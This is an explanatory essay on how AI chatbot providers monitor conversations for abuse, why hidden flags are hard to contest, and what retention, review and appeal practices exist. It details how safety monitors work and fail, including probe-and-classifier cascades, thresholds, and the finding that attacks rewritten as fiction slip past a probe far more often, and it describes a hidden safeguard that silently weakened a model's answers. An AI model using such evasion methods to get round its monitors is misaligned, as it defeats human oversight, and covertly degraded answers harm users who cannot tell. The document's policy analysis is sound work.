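# Contesting AI abuse monitoring when users never learn they were flagged

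## Why a hidden flag is hard to contest

Companies that run AI chatbots use software, and sometimes staff, to check conversations for breaches of their rules and for signs that somebody may come to harm. Microsoft calls this abuse monitoring in its documentation for businesses that build on its AI services, and other providers do much the same under other names. Users will notice if they lose an account over it, but a provider can also store a conversation for longer, have an employee read it or switch the user to a weaker model without telling them. Users who never learn of such a step can't object to it, even when it is based on a mistake.

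Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a thriller chapter in which a man plans to shoot a judge outside a courthouse. The man studies the judge's routine, buys a rifle and writes down dates. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the conversation as likely planning of violence. The provider's system then flags the account, meaning it records that the account may involve danger. A reviewer reads the chapter and the conversations around it, sees that it is fiction and closes the case. The provider keeps a copy, and the novelist goes on writing without being told about the flag.

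Nobody told the novelist, so this was a silent flag, and the reading and longer storage were silent measures. It was also a false positive, meaning a flag on a conversation that involved no misuse or danger. If the reviewer had mistaken the chapter for a real plan and reported the novelist to the police without a government request, that report would have been a referral.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag conversations for trained staff, who assess them in context and can dismiss a flag as low risk. OpenAI accepts that people write about violence in fiction and that automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. It lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The document does not mention telling users about flags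 that lead to no action.

Storage is the easiest silent measure to describe precisely. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's help page for consumers who use its chatbot Claude, the company removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the automated safety systems flag the conversation as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The automated flag triggers the longer storage, and Anthropic gives no shorter period for a flag that a reviewer later overturns. Under those terms, the novelist could delete the flagged chapter the same evening, and Anthropic could still keep a copy for up to two years and the scores for longer.

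### What contesting a decision takes

Researchers who study automated decisions call the ability to challenge them contestability, and they disagree about how much the word covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, take a wider view. They analysed 65 submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals had sent to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework, and drew out the steps a challenge would have to go through. A companion paper, Lyons, Velloso and Miller's *Designing for Contestation* (2021), takes a similar set of features from Australian administrative law, the law under which people challenge decisions by government agencies.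 Between them the two papers support five requirements:

1. Knowing that somebody has made a decision. An Australian agency sends the person notice, along with instructions for seeking a review.
2. Knowing the grounds. A person with the right to appeal can ask for a statement of reasons, which should set out the findings of fact and the evidence behind them.
3. A place to complain, by a route that an ordinary person can find and follow.
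4. A reviewer other than the first decider. The agency usually looks again first, and a tribunal or court may come after it.
5. Power to correct. Some reviewers can make a fresh decision, while a court may only be able to order the agency to decide again.

The second requirement takes more than a general explanation of how a system works. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) lists the evidence a person needs, including the data about them used in the decision and a chance to supply more information. That chance would probably settle the novelist's case, since the missing fact is that the gunman is a character in chapter eleven. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) addresses the fourth requirement by proposing that private firms set up an appeal unit separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above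 it. The firm could not take away reviewers' right to see the record.

When the first requirement is met, people have something to contest even if any of the last four is missing. Lyons and colleagues describe how the Houston school district rated its teachers with a statistical scoring system and ended some of their contracts based on the scores. The company that designed the system refused to release its code or methods. Twelve teachers and their union sued and won, arguing that nobody can meaningfully challenge a decision with so little information. The teachers didn't know the grounds for the decisions, but they knew they had lost their jobs, which was enough for them to sue for an explanation. Lyons and colleagues also cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them complained that instructions were missing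 or that their appeals got no reply. We know about these failures of the third and fourth requirements because the users knew what had happened to them.

The novelist is worse placed, even at a provider that does everything else well. The company may have a clear appeal form and a separate appeals team with the power to delete the chapter and the score, but an appeal starts only when a user complains, and the novelist has no reason to. Nor can the novelist ask for the grounds of a decision they don't know about. The technical literature tends to assume that users know they were flagged. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) puts appeals at the end of the review stage, where a language model explains the violation to the user and collects the user's reply. This works only if the provider has already contacted the user.

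In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the right to be heard "has little reality or worth unless one is informed". A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts into one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' claims for mismanagement, but the bank had announced the proceeding only in a local newspaper. The Court ruled that the bank had to notify the beneficiaries whose addresses it had, at least by ordinary mail.

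Private companies can create the same gap without a court. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of an advertising network that withholds certain ads from people whose internet addresses suggest a poor neighbourhood. Those people may never realise they were excluded. The EU's older data protection directive gave people a right to learn the logic behind significant automated decisions, but this was little help to anyone who didn't know about the decision.

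Keeping flags hidden also hurts accuracy. A group at Monash University argued in one of the Australian submissions that a failing AI system can go undetected for a long time if people cannot contest its decisions. Novelists who never learn they were flagged cannot report mistaken flags, which leaves the provider's own reviewers to find them.

### The comparison with wiretaps

A person cannot sue over a wiretap they do not know about. Surveillance law has faced this difficulty for about half a century, so it is the natural place to look for remedies. Two European courts have developed much of the law on this problem.

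The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with that right only in accordance with the law, and only where the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime. Article 13 gives people whose Convention rights are violated the right to an effective remedy before a national authority.

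The other is the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law, including its data protection rules. The two courts apply different treaties, but their surveillance rulings are closely aligned. A 2015 post on the academic blog Strasbourg Observers described one Strasbourg judgment as the follow-up to one from Luxembourg.

The European Court of Human Rights' case law on secret surveillance begins with *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five Germans, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a 1968 statute that let the authorities open mail and listen to telephone calls. The statute barred people from contesting the surveillance in the ordinary courts, and the authorities did not have to tell everyone they had monitored. None of the five knew whether they had been monitored themselves. The court warned that if surveillance stays unknown and therefore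 unchallengeable, Article 8 "could to a large extent be reduced to a nullity". It also read Article 13 as covering anyone who claims a violation, because people must be able to complain of a violation before they can prove one.

Germany still won the case, in part because independent bodies supervised the surveillance. The court reasoned that because people under surveillance cannot start or take part in a review, the procedures themselves must provide equivalent protection. Surveillance law has since relied on three kinds of substitute. Authorities can tell people they were monitored once doing so no longer defeats the purpose of the surveillance (subsequent notification). Courts can let people challenge a monitoring system without proving it was used on them (an abstract challenge). An independent oversight body can inspect the secret files and order corrections.

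The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Article 8 restrains public authorities, and a chatbot provider is a private company. Unlike an eavesdropper, the provider also has to process the novelist's text to answer. The European Court of Human Rights considered a closer situation in *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), where the Post Office, which then ran the British telephone network, had equipment that logged the numbers people dialled. The court accepted that a telephone service may legitimately keep such logs for billing or to investigate abuse of the service. It still found that releasing them to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with Article 8 rights. So a company's good reason for holding information does not automatically justify every later use of it.

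### Reasons for silence

There are serious reasons not to tell users they were flagged, and the most familiar is that a notice could tip off a suspect. If a reviewer believes a user is planning to shoot a judge, a notice could prompt the user to destroy evidence, change methods or act sooner. The German government made an equivalent argument for its 1968 surveillance statute, and added that a suspect could file a legal complaint just to find out whether anybody was listening. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the danger may last for years after the surveillance stops. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, favour telling users about a referral once the risk has ended, and concede that telling them earlier could defeat its purpose.

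Notices also reveal information about the detector. Someone who wants help with a weapon could word the same request twenty ways, see which versions drew a notice, and then use wording that stays just below the threshold. OpenAI counts sophisticated attempts to evade its safeguards among its hard cases, and the judges in *Klass* accepted that notifying people could expose the working methods of intelligence services. Notifying users about harmless flags carries the same risk, because the provider may be unable to tell a novelist from someone posing as one. This concern has limits, because providers already tell users about bans, which also show them that they have crossed a line. Notice of every flag would give a patient offender more information, but how much more depends on what the notice contains.

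Notifying users also costs money. A system that errs on the side of caution will raise many flags that nobody acts on, and telling users about every one would alarm people needlessly and bring in many replies for staff to answer. In *Mullane*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted expense as an excuse for not notifying some people. The bank did not have to track down beneficiaries whose interests were remote or conjectural, but it did have to write to those whose names and addresses were already on its books. A chatbot provider can usually reach its account holders through the service itself, so sending the message is cheap, and the main expense is handling the replies.

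These reasons are stronger for some flags than for others. For instance, once a reviewer has dismissed the flag on the courthouse chapter, telling the user would not tip off a suspect.

### Existence, criteria and individual use

Disputes about secret monitoring get confused because a provider can keep three different things secret: that it monitors users, what criteria it applies, and whether it has monitored a particular person.

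The large providers disclose that they monitor users, and OpenAI and Anthropic both describe it on public pages, but they are less open about their criteria. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies to see when each would report a user to the authorities on its own initiative, and none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. OpenAI came closest with "imminent and credible", which describes a degree of risk but not what would establish it. For individual use, none of the six stated that it tells users after a referral.

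A provider may keep a person's flag secret to avoid tipping them off. If it fears that users will evade detection, it has reason to withhold both the flag and some of the criteria, such as the exact classifier score that triggers a flag. Neither concern gives it much reason to hide that it monitors users.

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Malone*. The law had to be clear enough to show the public in what circumstances and on what conditions the police could listen, but it did not have to let people foresee when the police would listen to them and adapt their conduct. Britain lost because nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of the power to intercept rested on legal rules and which on the government's discretion. A state may therefore conceal an individual wiretap, at least for a time, but it has to publish the rules for wiretapping.

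Publishing rules does not tell people when those rules have been applied to them. The bank in *Mullane* had earlier mailed many of its beneficiaries the relevant parts of the statute, but the Supreme Court held that this did not replace notice of the proceeding itself. A privacy policy leaves the novelist in much the same position. The novelist can read on Anthropic's help page that flagged conversations stay on file for up to two years, but will not learn there that the conversation about the courthouse chapter was flagged.

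## How providers scan conversations and where errors enter

Suppose the novelist wrote the courthouse chapter in ChatGPT. Software would first have to flag it, and at each later stage someone could catch that mistake or repeat it. According to OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety, the process starts with automated detection, followed by review by trained staff, deeper investigation of some cases, and a decision. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft use similar processes but differ in who reads the conversations and how long the records are kept.

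### Automated detection

OpenAI's tools include blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models. Blocklists and hash matching detect material the company already knows about. A blocklist is a list of banned items, such as particular words or web addresses, and a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. According to its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI compares all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. It also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and a human moderator checks what they flag.

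Hashes can't catch the courthouse chapter because its text is new, and a blocklist would probably miss it too. Judging it takes a classifier or a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company either gives a Claude model instructions for the task or trains it further, and it can run several classifiers on the same conversation, each looking for a specific type of harm.

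Having a large model read every message would be expensive, so providers put a cheap check in front of a costly one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cheap check is a linear probe. A chatbot computes long lists of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing, because the chatbot has to compute the numbers anyway. If the total passes a threshold, a second classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two:

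final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer. Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second classifier therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe had passed to it.

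At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a similar arrangement for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above a higher one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model to decide. Sending about 8% of prompts to the Gemini model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the Gemini model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

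### Scoring a conversation or an account

A single message may reveal very little, since a question about a courthouse's opening hours or about rifles is usually harmless. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns within long conversations and across separate ones. Its automated systems also keep a history of each account's violations and warn users that their accounts may be closed.

Microsoft gives more detail about how it scores patterns in Azure OpenAI, its service for selling access to OpenAI's models. Classifiers first give each piece of harmful text a severity level. A second system then scores the customer's usage over time by how often such text appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards raise the score. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the policy for developers who build on its Gemini models, applies at the level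 of the project, the account unit under which a developer sends requests. Google may send a project to manual review if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity".

Looking at many messages together reduces random errors, since an innocent user is unlikely to trip a detector ten times by accident. But the detector's errors about the novelist are not random. Thirty chapters about the same gunman would each look like planning, for the same reason, so a score that rises with repetition would go up with every chapter. Scoring by project adds another problem, because a developer may serve thousands of people through one project, and a few of them could bring everyone else's conversations under suspicion.

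### Review, investigation and decision

OpenAI's reviewers consider a flag in context, including the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag or pass it on for a more detailed review. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI opens an in-depth investigation that assesses the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI says only a limited subset of cases gets this far. After the investigation, the company may do nothing, ban the user or make a referral.

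It is unclear whether a person looks at every flag. The April statement says that trained staff assess an account or conversation whenever the system flags it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which the company updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The difference matters to the novelist because a human reader would probably notice the chapter heading.

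At Microsoft, an AI model usually does the first review. An employee may step in when the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or when automated review is unavailable. Employees need a manager's approval each time they access data, and reviewers for services running in the European Economic Area are located there. At Google, authorised staff follow written guidelines to confirm or correct the software's classification.

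Microsoft also lets businesses that handle highly confidential material apply to opt out of human review, under what it calls modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves them, its employees do not read their prompts. According to a post on its community site, Microsoft also does not store their prompts or the answers. Microsoft warns in its documentation that detection may be less accurate without human review, and tells these customers to be ready to respond to notices of suspected abuse. Opting out also removes a reviewer who might have noticed that a flag was wrong.

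### What each stage leaves on file

Scanning first produces a record of the conversation and the classifier's score. Scoring over time adds an account history, and human review adds a confirmed or corrected classification. The storage periods that providers publish mostly cover the conversation and the score. OpenAI's April statement gives no storage period for its reviewers' and investigators' findings.

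Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same retention periods for business customers' flagged chats as its consumer page. OpenAI's data guide for developers describes abuse monitoring logs that may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The usual retention period for Microsoft is 30 days, according to Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator who answered a customer's question in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. According to Microsoft's documentation, its abuse monitoring system does not store what the AI reviewer reads.

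| Service | Ordinary storage | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude API, for developers (Anthropic) | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | No separate period given |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
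| Azure OpenAI (Singh; Microsoft) | Up to 30 days | A sample may go into a separate store for human review |

Anthropic can delete the text of the courthouse chapter after two years and keep the score for another five. If the novelist learned of the score in year four, nobody could check it against the conversation. Under Google's shorter retention period, a mistake leaves fewer traces, but the evidence that anyone made it also disappears sooner.

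Users can do little to shorten the time a provider keeps a flagged conversation. The provider can keep a copy even if the user deletes the conversation or has it in incognito mode. On its business plans, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them for breaching its usage policy. Users who aren't told about a flag can't tell whether the 30-day limit applies to their chats.

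Providers also differ on whether they can use flagged conversations to train software. Google says it doesn't use data logged for abuse monitoring to train or fine-tune any AI model. Microsoft says the same of the material its AI reviewer reads. Anthropic's promise for its strongest models is narrower. In a passage quoted in lebovic's Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the company promises not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for any "non-safety-related purpose". That wording would allow it to train a safety classifier on flagged chats. Real attempts at misuse are better training material than invented ones, but the classifier would also learn from any mislabeled conversations.

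### The 30-day rule for stronger models

Some business customers used to have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider kept no prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic restricted this arrangement on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days of storage for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest models, even when customers used them through another company's cloud. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations for safety purposes.

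The argument for the rule was that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage campaign may consist of many requests that all look ordinary. A system that discards each request as soon as it has answered can't compare them. Anthropic paired the rule with limits on staff access. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. The reviewers can't copy or export the text, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Eligible organisations can also get access logs, which may show them that somebody at Anthropic opened one of their conversations.

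Businesses objected to the data retention rule anyway. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that firms in finance, health care and law found the rule hard to reconcile with their own privacy duties. In August OpenAI offered an alternative, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the content for patterns of misuse. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. However, OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

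Anthropic followed within weeks with its own version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It also lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, and it sends flags directly to them. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers. It told them that human review of flags still helps by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives", and many replied that the reviewers had to be their own staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention while the new system rolls out, but the classifiers still check all their traffic.

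So large companies have negotiated something close to what the novelist lacks. They hold the records, they are told about flags, and their own staff can check whether a flag was right. But the customer in these arrangements is the organisation, so an employee whose conversation triggered an alert will find out only if the employer chooses to tell them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if it is looking for something rare enough. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any provider. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which gives:

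- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true flags
- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because *p* is one in 100,000 here, lowering the false-positive rate *f* can prevent far more errors than improving detection. Detecting every violation would add only ten true flags, while cutting *f* to a tenth of its value would remove 9,000 false ones.

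Human review greatly reduces the number of false flags. If reviewers uphold 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 200 false cases remain. The process has missed 14 of the dangerous conversations, most of them at the detection stage. About 70% of the people still under suspicion have done nothing wrong, even though a trained reviewer has read each conversation. The share of false flags that reviewers uphold may also be higher than 2%, because the only harmless conversations they see are ones that already looked dangerous to the software.

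The number of innocent people affected depends on whether the provider acts before or after review. In this example, acting on the automated flag affects 10,000 of them, and waiting for review reduces that to 200. Anthropic's two-year storage starts at the automated flag. The proportion of mistakes among Anthropic's flags should be lower than in this example, since breaches of a usage policy are far more common than plans to kill somebody. Still, a measure that starts before anyone has read the conversation will apply to every false positive the software produces.

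### What the published error rates measure

Providers publish several figures that look like error rates, but most measure something else. The first came from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), which reported that an earlier version of its weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The figure includes any extra refusals that were justified. Few people in a random sample of that size are likely to be seeking a nuclear weapon, so most of those refusals were probably mistakes.

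In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues measured that the newer system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure counts correct and false flags together, so false flags can't exceed 0.05% of all queries, or 5,000 in every 10 million. The same paper gives refusal rates on real traffic for three other designs, ranging from 0.036% to 0.073%. These rates depend partly on the threshold the team chose for flagging. For several of its classifiers, the team set the threshold so that they would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

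When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards, which hand some requests to a weaker model, were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. It also includes requests that Anthropic wanted to divert. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards broad, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that they initially covered almost all biology questions. In the company's tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. As a precaution, the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, which fall within what Anthropic calls a safety margin.

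Only Kramár and colleagues report false-positive rates in the strict sense, because they tested their detectors on prompts whose correct classification they already knew. The probe they selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations on the subject. It also missed 8.6% of short requests for help with an attack. The work shaped the probes that Google deployed with Gemini, but the error rates of those probes may differ from these test results.

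The probe flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, a gap that reflects a deliberate decision. To choose a threshold, the team weighted each kind of mistake: 50 for flagging an ordinary prompt, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless security question. Protecting ordinary users first makes sense because very few prompts are attacks, but it means that innocent questions from people who work in security or are studying it are nearly ten times as likely to be flagged as everybody else's.

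OpenAI has published less. The section of its EU report for 2024 on accuracy and the "possible rate of error" gives no error rate. In that section, OpenAI says that trained staff usually decide on violations that can lead to someone losing their account, and that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better than the old one on an internal test. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes human oversight of the automated tools in general terms and leaves the figures to separate data templates.

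The published rates leave two large gaps for the novelist. They cover weapons, biology and hacking, but the courthouse chapter would go to a classifier for violence. They also cover only the software, not how often a human reviewer upholds a flag that should have been thrown out. In the illustration above, that rate determines whether 200 or 10,000 people are wrongly suspected.

### Typical mistakes

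Fiction is an obvious source of false positives, but providers have a good reason not to exempt it. Kramár and colleagues asked a Gemini model to rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as stories with the attack built in. Their selected probe missed 42% of these, about five times its miss rate for plainly worded attacks. Making a detector less sensitive to fiction would let even more of them through, but without that change it will keep flagging novelists.

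Legitimate research is hard to classify because it can look just like misuse. Google's test set of harmless security questions includes one asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. In biology, Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A researcher's request may be worded exactly like one from somebody with bad intentions, and the classifier usually has no way of knowing who is asking or why.

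People also vent. Somebody who has just lost a job may type that they could strangle their manager, and OpenAI acknowledges that users bring fear and anger to ChatGPT. Software that relies on wording has even more trouble with quotation. If a woman pastes in her former partner's threats and asks whether to go to the police, her message is full of threats that someone else made. In both cases, the surrounding conversation would probably make the meaning clear if somebody read it. In other cases, the conversation never included the fact that would explain the message, such as a novelist's publishing contract.

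Some errors enter before a classifier scans any conversations, because people label the examples it learns from. The studies collected in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* suggest that these annotators often disagree. In one study, they reached only moderate agreement about subtly toxic statements, and in another, their psychological traits affected how many messages they marked as harmful. Using a language model to label the examples instead replaces one bias with another. Safety-trained chat models, including GPT-3.5, tended to label harmless text as abusive, which the researchers attributed to training that rewards caution. Some other models tended to miss abuse.

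### Why silent errors persist

Users tend to complain about errors they can see. Fable 5 users could tell when they were switched to a weaker model because of a biology question, and Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. Within about two months of launch, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, and it asked users to keep sending feedback.

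Anthropic has also argued for hiding a safeguard. It released Fable 5 with invisible restrictions on using it to develop advanced language models, then made them visible after criticism. In the announcement, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weak spots, while an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and therefore causes "very few false positives". Plausibly, then, secrecy can sometimes reduce the number of innocent people a system catches. But while the restrictions were hidden, the users best placed to report a false positive did not know they had encountered one, and Anthropic said in the same announcement that user reports help it tune its classifiers.

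When a reviewer dismisses the flag on the novelist's courthouse chapter, that decision can help correct the classifier even if the novelist never complains, as long as somebody records the reason and feeds it back. Mistaken flags that nobody reviews, or that a reviewer wrongly upholds, don't produce this feedback. Human raters may find some of them through the periodic checks of automated systems mentioned in OpenAI's EU report. Wrongly upheld flags can do more damage than unreviewed ones because they are recorded as correct. If a provider trained its next classifier on them, it would be training it to treat the courthouse chapter as a real plan.

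## What flagged users are told and what they can appeal

Whether the novelist learns of a mistaken flag depends mostly on what the provider does with it. If OpenAI banned the account over the courthouse chapter, the novelist would find out at the next login, but would see no sign of the flag if a reviewer simply read the chapter and closed the case. The table lists the possible consequences from mildest to most severe, with what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about each.

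| Consequence | Notice to the user | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag with no action | None described | None | None described |
| Longer storage | General policies only | The general rule | None described |
| Reading by staff | General policies only; some business customers get access logs | None | None described |
| Switch to another model | Anthropic: yes. OpenAI: depends on the product | Sometimes a category of risk | Feedback or a support request |
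| Warning | Yes | OpenAI publishes a list of common reasons | Yes, by email or form |
| Suspension | Yes, but sometimes only to a business customer | Sometimes an error code | Yes, through support or a review request |
| Ban | Anthropic: on login. OpenAI "may notify" | Anthropic: general grounds. OpenAI: at its discretion | Yes, by form or email |

### Flags that add up

A harmless flag may do no damage by itself, but flags can count towards a later decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that writes software, describes how the company uses strikes to track each account's risk over time. Experts review cases as they escalate. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cybersecurity features, or suspend or ban it.

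The card does not mention showing users their strikes. A security researcher could therefore be flagged several times, with no chance to explain, before getting a first warning. By then the earlier conversations may be weeks old, and the researcher may not remember why they asked those questions.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see when its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry handed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hidden safeguard covered requests about building advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not take comparable precautions, and its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

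Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in Fable 5's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, adjust the model's internal numbers as it ran, or use a small set of retrained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

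Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the passage that Willison quotes explicitly ruled that out. Users can sometimes detect a switch by checking which model answered. Under the original safeguard, the model would still have been Fable 5, so a researcher who got poor code back could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary failure.

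Critics objected for different reasons. Willison, a software developer and blogger, disliked a model silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, since users were notified when the filters triggered. It called the hidden safeguard the damaging part of the story. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, arguing that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everybody else have it.

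Anthropic changed course on 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a post reproduced in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time.

The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the notice works. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model and the user is told which model handled it. For developers, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a machine-readable category. Developers can instead choose an automatic fallback, and the response then records that another model answered.

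The new notice resolved Willison's complaint but not Howard's, because the restriction stayed in place. Falling back can also produce worse results. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. In another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. That is far above the launch average of under 5% of sessions, so people doing technical work may trigger the safeguards much more often than other users. They can see the fallback and send feedback, but Anthropic's help page on appeals has no procedure for challenging it.

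Anthropic had told the public that the hidden safeguard existed and roughly what would trigger it, and had concealed only its use in individual cases. This disclosure let critics contest the policy without showing that Anthropic had weakened their own answers, which they could hardly have shown. But somebody had to find one passage in a very long document, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. If Anthropic had left the passage out, the safeguard could have run for months without anyone knowing what to object to.

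### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried something similar in ChatGPT. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a safety router (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could send a message to a different model, which would handle it with extra care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

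The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch. Some paying subscribers were angry that they could pick a model and then get a different one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the router off, and one complained of "silent overrides". Users could ask about each reply, but those who didn't know about the router had no reason to.

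OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) confirmed the practice and gave signs of acute distress as an example of what triggers a switch. OpenAI had consulted mental health experts and wanted the replacement model to calm the conversation and point people to help. That purpose was quite different from that of the Fable 5 safeguard, and the new model was not necessarily worse for the user. There is also some case for not telling the user about the switch, because a person in distress might take a notice as a rebuke.

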